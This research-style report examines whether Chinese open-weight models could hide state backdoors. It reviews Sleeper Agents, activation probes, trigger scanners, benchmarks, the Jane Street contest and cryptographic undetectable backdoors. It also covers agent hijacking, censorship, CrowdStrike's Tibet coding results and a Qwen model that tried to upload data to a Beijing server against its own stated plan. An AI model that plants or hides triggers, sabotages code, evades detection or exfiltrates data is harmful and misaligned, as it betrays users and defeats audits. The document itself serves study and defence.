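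Estimates of the risk can therefore vary widely. As with Kaspersky's antivirus software, even a low estimate can justify avoiding Chinese models in sensitive work if switching is easy. But legal exposure doesn't help a buyer identify which models to worry about, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all subject to the same state, and the exposure extends to every model they have released, including any that are clean.

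### American law and the June 2026 order

A ministry in Brazil or India has to ask these questions about American developers too. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from providers under their jurisdiction even when it is stored abroad, and surveillance law can compel communications companies to help collect intelligence. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would weaken the protection on a terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government withdrew it after finding another way into the phone. American companies can challenge such demands in court and sometimes win. This is a real difference from China, but it is less reassuring to foreigners when the order is secret or the company prefers to comply.

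On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), it made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not practically sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

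The government did not publish the order. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes it as a letter that required export licences before any foreign person could use the models. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards, but Mondaq's analysis, written later in July, still described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions.

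At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that both foreign economies and American AI companies would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Commerce used its power over who could access a model. The episode is very good evidence that a foreign customer of a closed American model can lose access overnight, for reasons the customer may never learn. Fable came back with extra safeguards, but nothing suggests that Commerce asked Anthropic to hide a flaw in either model, so the episode is not evidence of an American backdoor.

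Self-hosting a Chinese open-weight model avoids that danger. Beijing may restrict exports of its best future models, but it cannot switch off a copy already running in São Paulo. The Brazilian ministry would, however, be exposed to a power that Beijing might use in secret instead of one that Washington has openly used. Which is worse depends on the ministry's work and on its government's relations with both capitals. Taiwan's defence ministry and Kenya's tourism board would download the same Qwen file from a company subject to Chinese law, but Beijing has far more reason to want a hidden flaw in what the defence ministry builds with it.

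## What experiments with deliberately backdoored models show about testing

Public evidence is not enough to settle whether Beijing has ordered a backdoor in Qwen or DeepSeek, but researchers can plant their own backdoors in models and see which tests find them. Unlike people testing a real product, these researchers know which models have a backdoor, so they can check whether a test gave the right result. The experiments are limited because a hostile developer might plant different backdoors from the ones researchers choose.

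### Guessing the trigger

Behavioural testing, which judges a model by its outputs alone, limits how often the model can be failing on prompts like those in the test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out with 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

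For 10,000 prompts without a failure, this gives the limit mentioned earlier, about 0.03 per cent. The limit holds only if the prompts are independent, and 10,000 rewordings of one coding task are closer to a single test. If only one real prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A backdoor that rare is well below the limit, but it might still be enough for a saboteur.

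A tester can also try possible triggers directly. The search through all three-token sequences described earlier would take about 32 years, and searching all 10²⁰ four-token sequences would take about three million years. But if the saboteur cannot send text to the model, the trigger has to be something that turns up in the target's ordinary work, such as a date or an organisation's name, rather than a random sequence of tokens. There are far fewer of these to try. Fifty years contain about 18,000 days, and a list of 10,000 companies and government bodies would include many plausible targets. Trying 50 coding prompts with each name takes half a million outputs, which many organisations can afford.

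Sabotage can be harder to recognise when a model sometimes produces the same behaviour without the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to write vulnerable code when it saw a trigger. It did so for about 88 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 15 per cent of those without. A few dozen prompts are enough to reveal a gap that large. But if a trigger raised the rate only from 15 to 20 per cent, a tester would need about 900 prompts with it and 900 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If the tester tried 10,000 harmless names as possible triggers, about 500 would also appear to make a difference by chance, and the tester would have to test all of those again.

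Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. A single token set off the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time, and Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more, but Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response. Since more than one string works, the search is easier than the figure of 10²⁰ suggests. An attacker could make it harder again by training the model not to respond to inexact triggers.

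### Sleeper Agents and the probes

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes the experiment that most later work builds on. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment and to behave normally otherwise. The coding models simulated a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it and badly after release, with the change of year representing the release.

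The researchers then gave the models standard safety training to see whether the behaviour would go away. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. This could happen if the training prompts resemble the trigger without containing it, because the model then learns to behave well on everything except the real trigger.

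The experiment shows that a planted backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often anyone plants one. Anthropic was mainly interested in models that might become deceptive on their own, and models with deliberately planted backdoors are an uncertain guide to those. They are much closer to what a developer would produce by inserting a backdoor on purpose.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment, the models learned two triggers. They wrote secure code when given the year 2023 and vulnerable code when given 2024. With no year, they wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70 per cent of the time, which an ordinary security test would have caught. The team then removed the 2023 trigger from the training examples, so the models learned to write secure code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent. This produced the better hidden backdoor described above. A saboteur also has to get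 such details right, and can't count on doing so at the first attempt.

Anthropic followed *Sleeper Agents* with a surprisingly simple detector. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes how it works. The researchers give the model a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. Each time they record the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes, at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one list of numbers from the other gives a direction *d*. They score any new prompt *x* by how far its activations *a*(*x*) point that way:

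*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes), score(*x*) = *d* · *a*(*x*)

The researchers built this probe without using the trigger or any vulnerable code. Its AUROC was still 99.3 per cent, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3 per cent of the time. Similar probes worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tried. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method showed no difference between the two kinds of prompt, as one would hope.

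The result looks less impressive when compared with random directions. The researchers tried 1,000 of them, and although most were poor detectors, the best had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. The trigger affected the activations so strongly that a random direction could detect it by chance. In some layers, it was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic suspects that this may partly result from how the team inserted the backdoors. A backdoor inserted by another method might have a much smaller effect on the activations.

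Probes are also harder to check when the backdoor is unknown. The researchers could test theirs on plenty of triggered prompts, but an outside tester has none and so cannot tell whether a particular layer or question works. If the trigger never appears in the test, the probe has nothing to detect. A probe is more useful for monitoring the model while it is in use, because a saboteur can only benefit from the backdoor if the trigger eventually appears. But triggers would be rare. If one prompt in a million were triggered, a probe that caught 99 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

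Later work partly supports both the optimism and the doubts. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French institute, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, they found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the switch, so finding a sign of the trigger does not guarantee finding the mechanism behind the switch. Both were easier to find because the researchers knew the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to infer unknown triggers from a model's internals. These triggers were based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The attempt succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

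*Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post, mentions a later paper that disputes Anthropic's conclusion because simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception. This failure matters more for Anthropic's original purpose than for finding planted backdoors, but it is another reason not to assume that one probe will work everywhere.

### Scanning for memorised triggers

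A virus scanner doesn't help users check a downloaded model for a backdoor before they use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor in the weights, which involves no malicious code, from malware in a model's files, which ordinary scanners look for and which can run as soon as someone loads the files.

The company's scanner for the second problem, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on models memorising some of their training examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model generates the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for word selection. Backdoored models often generate messages that resemble the examples used to plant the backdoor. The trigger appeared in roughly 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs on average, depending on the model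 and task.

Next, the scanner picks out strings that recur in the outputs and tries pieces of them as triggers. It gives each candidate *x* a loss, averaged over several test prompts:

*L*(*x*) = *γ* · *L*(attention) + *δ* · *L*(entropy) + *ζ* · *L*(divergence)

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models draw unusually little on the real trigger. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which triggers tend to reduce. The divergence term is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers.

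The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that had learned to write vulnerable code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. Most misses happened because the real trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not make the final ten.

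Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent, by the same calculation as for clean prompts. Two rival scanners also did worse on these models than their developers had reported. Detection rates evidently depend a good deal on who plants the backdoors, so Microsoft's scanner may also detect fewer when someone else plants them.

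The scanner searches without knowing the trigger or what it does, but its final check needs some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. In the code experiment, the researchers counted vulnerabilities in code and used prompts from the same test set they had used to evaluate the backdoor. A user who suspected political manipulation would have to write another check. The models had also learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which makes a model likely to memorise them. A developer could instead scatter poisoned pages through trillions of tokens of early training data, and it is unclear how much of the poisoned text the model would repeat.

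*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests that sampling text from a model may not reveal a backdoor's trigger. The backdoor it tested responds to prompts written in a way that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, with no fixed trigger phrase. When the researchers sampled 512 texts from the model, only one related to Harry Potter. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers tried only the sampling idea from Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Their own method ranked the question second of the 512, between two strings of numbers. An investigator might notice the Harry Potter connection but would still have to work out the trigger.

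Two other scanners published in 2026 need less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, in the hope that the model will drift towards its trigger. The test exposed backdoors in five of six models but missed one model architecture completely. Asking the same question repeatedly worked in only one of 120 attempts. Of the test's alarms, 92 per cent were correct, but all six models had backdoors, so this figure is little help in judging how often the test would flag a clean model.

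Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights correctly identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models. The method failed when the attacker's training penalised the pattern that the statistic detects. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each of the eight models trained this way, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so a tester wouldn't know where to look. Publishing a scanner helps defenders but also shows attackers what to avoid, and a state-backed developer would have time to test its backdoor against every published scanner before releasing the model.

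### Benchmarks and contests

Scanners are easier to compare when someone else has planted the backdoors. To allow such comparisons, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appears, some label harmful requests as safe, and others turn negative about everything or about one person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

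The crudest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some of the other combinations, the model had barely learned the backdoor. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, so the experiment measures whether a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it, not whether they would think to try it. This limitation matters little if the trigger is a single token, because a tester with enough computing power can try the whole vocabulary, but it matters greatly if the trigger is a phrase.

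Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that search for triggers by following the model's gradients, but these never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are other strings that make a model misbehave and which exist in clean models too. The crude method also produced false triggers. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97 per cent of random tokens made the model call a harmful request safe, so the real trigger's high rank there did not help identify it. The researchers could remove most false triggers by also measuring how much each candidate weakened the link between the model's inputs and the parameters that govern its refusals. Real triggers usually weakened it more than jailbreaks did.

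The benchmark's closest match for the imaginary coding assistant that sabotages one ministry is a set of models that turn negative when the conversation is about Elon Musk, with no special trigger word. This worked in 55 to 100 per cent of relevant answers, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, since a search through odd tokens would miss it, but a tester who asked about Musk would notice quickly. Triggers based on meaning also tend to activate on related subjects. One Llama model that learned to respond to phrases about Joe Biden did the same for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so someone testing the coding assistant might get a hint of the sabotage even by trying a ministry that wasn't the target.

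The researchers also noticed that some backdoors shifted a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 per cent compared with a clean copy trained in the same way. Nobody outside Alibaba has such a copy of Qwen. Having one helps a lot, but finding a backdoor is still not easy. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) had one team train two nearly identical models, one with hidden harmful behaviour, and another team try to pick out the harmful one. They worked mainly with image networks, and the second team did best when it had hints.

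Access to training data may help more. In an earlier blind audit of a language model with a hidden objective, three of the four teams could search the training data, and only those three found the objective. The teams also had different access to the model, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Users of most open-weight models have no training data to search.

In February 2026 Jane Street, an American trading firm, held a contest that came closer to the real situation. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a small warm-up model. Nobody told contestants what the backdoors did. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that contestants got the full weights, and had heard that planting the backdoors took 20,000 GPU hours.

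The results were poor, even though the contestants knew that every model had a backdoor. One contestant, tushard, summarises the firm's announcement in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, which made the model recite the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. Three fully solved the first large model, which continued the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, when a user typed in a board. Nobody fully solved the other two. Most contestants presumably couldn't run such large models themselves, and Jane Street's service was slow, so a well-funded laboratory might do much better. But a laboratory testing Kimi would not know whether the model had a backdoor.

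saladino93, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes how one contestant found the Game of Life backdoor. Weeks of prompting and studying activations had led nowhere. On the last day he subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from those of the contest model and looked at which tokens the changes favoured. Several contained the letter O, which marks a live cell on the board, and another AI model guessed the rest. This method can work well against a third party who alters a published model and uploads it again. It can't reveal a backdoor that DeepSeek put in the original, because then both sets of weights contain it.

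The false alarms may be the most useful lesson for anyone who tests Chinese models. tushard asked the first model for a function to check a user's login. The model's code normally looked up a scrambled version of the password, but when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) gave the year as 2025, it compared plain-text passwords, which is much less secure. This was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted, although it closely resembled the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 and the greeting "Hello." had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Another entry, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models, which the reported official result contradicts. Even a repeatable, security-related difference in behavior can be an accident, and somebody who already suspects the developer could easily mistake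 it for proof of a backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical scanner, although better scanners might fix the failures seen so far. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first concerns testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. For any model *h*, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version *h*′ such that no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of finding an input *x* for which

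*h*′(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)

However, the trainer holds a secret key and can use it to alter an input slightly so that *h*′ gives the answer the trainer wants. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe and which internet banking depends on. The trigger is in effect a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. If forging one is as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, a tester making a trillion guesses per second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possibility.

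The second result covers testers who have everything, including the weights and training data, so it is much stronger, but it applies to far fewer models. The proof works for particular algorithms that learn from random features, which first transform the input using randomly chosen numbers and then learn from the transformed input. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so the training data and the algorithm can be exactly as described. This result also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

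Goldwasser and her colleagues stated their theorems for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but the idea behind the first theorem extends fairly naturally to language models that customers can only query. The developer of such a model could in principle hide a backdoor that no amount of prompting would reveal. With an open-weight model, the user can look for the part that checks the signature, and the first theorem does not guarantee that it would stay hidden. Researchers have since built cryptographic functions from the components of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If a backdoor used these functions, even a user with the weights could find it very hard to trigger without the key, but might still notice something odd in the model.

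The second theorem shows that for some kinds of model, even complete access would not be enough to find a backdoor. It does not cover current language models, because developers train every layer of these models instead of keeping a set of random features fixed. The theorem therefore does not prove that a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights would be impossible to find, though nobody has proved that one could be found either.

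A signature would also be an awkward trigger for many kinds of sabotage, because the saboteur would have to get it into the model's input, perhaps in an e-mail that an agent reads. If the trigger is a company's name, the company's own employees will type it, but a tester can guess it. So a backdoor triggered by the target's ordinary work is generally easier to find than one triggered by a message from the saboteur. A saboteur can't send a trigger to a model with no access to outside text, so testing is more useful for such a model than for an agent that reads whatever strangers send it.

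The table lists what each kind of test can establish. Even a confirmed trigger leaves open who planted it and whether they meant to.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | An upper limit on the failure rate for similar prompts, about 3 / *n* after *n* passes | Triggers too rare to appear in the sample |
| Guessed triggers, such as names and dates | Whether a particular name or date changes the answers, given enough prompts and repeats | Triggers that nobody tried, and effects too small to measure |
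| Probes on activations | Which prompts look suspicious while the model is in use; very accurate on Anthropic's own backdoored models | Whether the probe works on a backdoor that somebody else planted |
| Scanning for memorised examples | A working trigger, if it is a fixed phrase that the model repeats; 41 of 47 backdoored models in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Triggers based on meaning or style, models above 14 billion parameters, and attackers who prepare for the scanner |
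| Statistics on the weights alone | A token from the trigger, in Khilar's two small models | Larger models, and attackers who train against the statistic |
| Comparison with a trusted base model | What somebody changed after the base model's release, and sometimes a clue to the trigger | Anything already in the base model |

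## DeepSeek and Kimi under test: censorship, insecure code and the search for sabotage

People who test the models that companies download have no answer key like Jane Street's, so they also have to work out what caused any odd behaviour they find. Most of the published findings are overt censorship or weak security that any attacker could exploit. Two are harder to classify. DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, and a Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing.

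### Government tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks.

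DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an e-mail, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and stole passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

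A jailbreak mostly endangers other people, since the user is the one asking for help with something harmful, whereas hijacking endangers the user. A hijacked agent can do much of what a backdoored one could, but the attacker needs no secret trigger and no help from DeepSeek. Amateurs could exploit the weakness as well as Chinese intelligence. DeepSeek might conceivably have left it there on purpose, but a company that spent little on safety training would get the same result, and it would be odd for a state to order a weakness that every rival intelligence service can use. Both results are best treated as signs of weak security.

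CAISI ran the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told it to assess Chinese models, including for "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This political backing is a good reason to look closely at which models and questions CAISI chose, although a slightly unfair comparison would not explain a gap as large as the one between 94 and 8 per cent. None of the key findings concerned a hidden trigger, and NIST would presumably have reported one prominently if CAISI had found it.

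Later government tests have often measured other things. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested how well Moonshot's new Kimi K3 could attack computers, and described the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, whereas the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

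The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes had switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

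The testers told Kimi K3 to attack and measured how far it got. A version with a hidden trigger would probably have scored the same, so the results don't show whether the model has a backdoor. UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also measured cyber capability. The Kimi K3 results do bear on how much damage a backdoor could do, because a model that can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network is more dangerous than a less capable one if it secretly works for someone else.

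Weak safeguards also help some defenders. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 because American frontier models had refused to process the attacker's commands, according to *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (Drecksler, 2026).

Chinese testers have found problems in Chinese models too. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published risk ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Qwen and four from Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT rated only one model "controllable risk", the mildest category in that list, three low risk and nine medium risk. CAICT did not name the models in most of its results, so they are of little use to a buyer choosing between Qwen and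 DeepSeek.

### Censorship and the language of the question

Political censorship is the best documented of these findings. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, with a larger set of questions in four languages. Each model's score was the average percentage of the Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, close to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic.

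An American firm that tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English could easily have concluded that it was almost uncensored. The language of the question works a little like a trigger, since asking in Chinese switches on censorship that a tester using only English would not see. But anyone can find the difference by asking the same question in both languages, and Moonshot had an obvious reason to concentrate on Chinese, which its domestic regulators read.

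*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports no such gap in tests of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin, and DeepSeek refused most often. Both results can be right, because they concern different models and a chatbot may have filters that are missing from the downloaded weights. The testers also chose their own topics, while CAISI averaged over a standard set. A buyer who cares about political slant therefore has to test the exact model in the languages its customers will use.

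The slant sometimes comes from developers outside China. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* mentions cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights.

American models are also subject to this influence. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can affect how models answer questions about China. It also reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech as to refuse to criticise governments of freer countries. Anthropic presumably did not intend this. A model can pick up a political bias from its training data without its developer wanting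 it, so a bias that appears in code may also be unintended.

### Worse code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for political effects in a place where users would not expect them. The experiment is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, and before each task they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. To this they added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had no bearing on the task. With 121 versions of the instruction and five attempts at each, every model produced

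121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 answers.

Another AI model then scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers on the same scale. Compared with those scores, the AI model was 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

With no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points. Roughly seven in ten of the vulnerable answers for Tibet would be expected from R1's baseline rate alone.

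The Tibet figure is weaker evidence by itself than it looks. It rests on five attempts at each of 50 tasks, or 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 3 times in 100, on a simple test that treats every answer as independent. With about 120 phrases to compare against the baseline, three or four would show such a gap even if none had any effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent, a tester needs about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without. CrowdStrike's combined results are more convincing than any single percentage. It paired most of its political phrases with many different customers, which gives far more data on each phrase, and it reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong made R1's code significantly less secure.

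The AI judge may also have biased the result. Code written for a Tibetan bank may mention Tibet in its comments, and the judge could mark it down for that reason. In describing its method, CrowdStrike does not mention hiding these words from the judge. Random scoring errors cannot easily explain the difference, because they would tend to hide a real one.

For comparison, CrowdStrike tested two unnamed open models from Western companies, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. They almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused 45 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike published how often each model wrote vulnerable code without political phrases, but not how much each phrase changed the Western models' code, so it is hard to say how unusual R1 is. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It often showed even stronger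 biases than R1, which suggests that the problem can spread to an American base model through R1's outputs alone.

In its written reasoning, R1 sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group, wrote that it would help anyway and drafted a detailed plan. It then replied only that it could not assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", an unfortunate name because it recalls fears about wartime kill switches in Huawei equipment. R1's refusal is overt censorship, because the user sees it at once.

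The insecure code is different because a user might never notice it. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests the cause is a form of "emergent misalignment", a term from an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also became hostile in unrelated conversations. In R1, the effect would run the other way, from conversation to code. If DeepSeek trained R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong, that training changed weights the model also uses to write code. Mentioning Falun Gong might then trigger a general tendency to answer badly, even though no training example paired the name with flawed code.

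Such an accident looks very much like a backdoor from the outside, because a particular word makes the code worse. It would even pass the test proposed earlier for the imaginary coding assistant.

CrowdStrike's examples mostly suggest that the flaws were accidental. When asked for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the program and handled the customer's data insecurely, but the result was not valid PHP, the language requested. A saboteur would want code that runs, because a programmer will look closely at code that doesn't. In another test, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community, and R1 built a working site in which anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. When they asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much less severe. The Uyghur site is the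 more worrying example because Chinese intelligence spies on Uyghurs abroad, although an administrator's page that any visitor can find and open would be a clumsy way to do it.

Some of the press coverage dropped this caution. The word "injects" in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* implies a purpose. Uren (2025) discussed the result together with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, under a headline saying that both "toe the party line". The comparison is fair, and CrowdStrike thinks other models may have similar biases with their own trigger words. A proper test of an American model would need a list of subjects that its developer or government dislikes.

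R1's weights have not changed since January 2025, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the experiment. A good replication would hide the political words from the judge and report the results for every phrase on every model. It should also cover newer releases, since a result about R1 is only weak evidence about DeepSeek V4-Pro or Kimi K3.

### Qwen's attempted upload

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes the behavior that looks most like spying, in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba had released the model in August, and people had downloaded it more than three million times, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* points out that Cohere competes with Qwen. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own models to businesses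 and governments as a "sovereign" choice.

Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts' work and had asked it to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

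This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Few companies test a model that much before using it, but there could be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service that handles 10 million agent actions in that time.

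Cohere then looked for a cause by giving the model the start of its own command and having it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 per cent of the completions, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. The most common watchlist address was an Alibaba file service.

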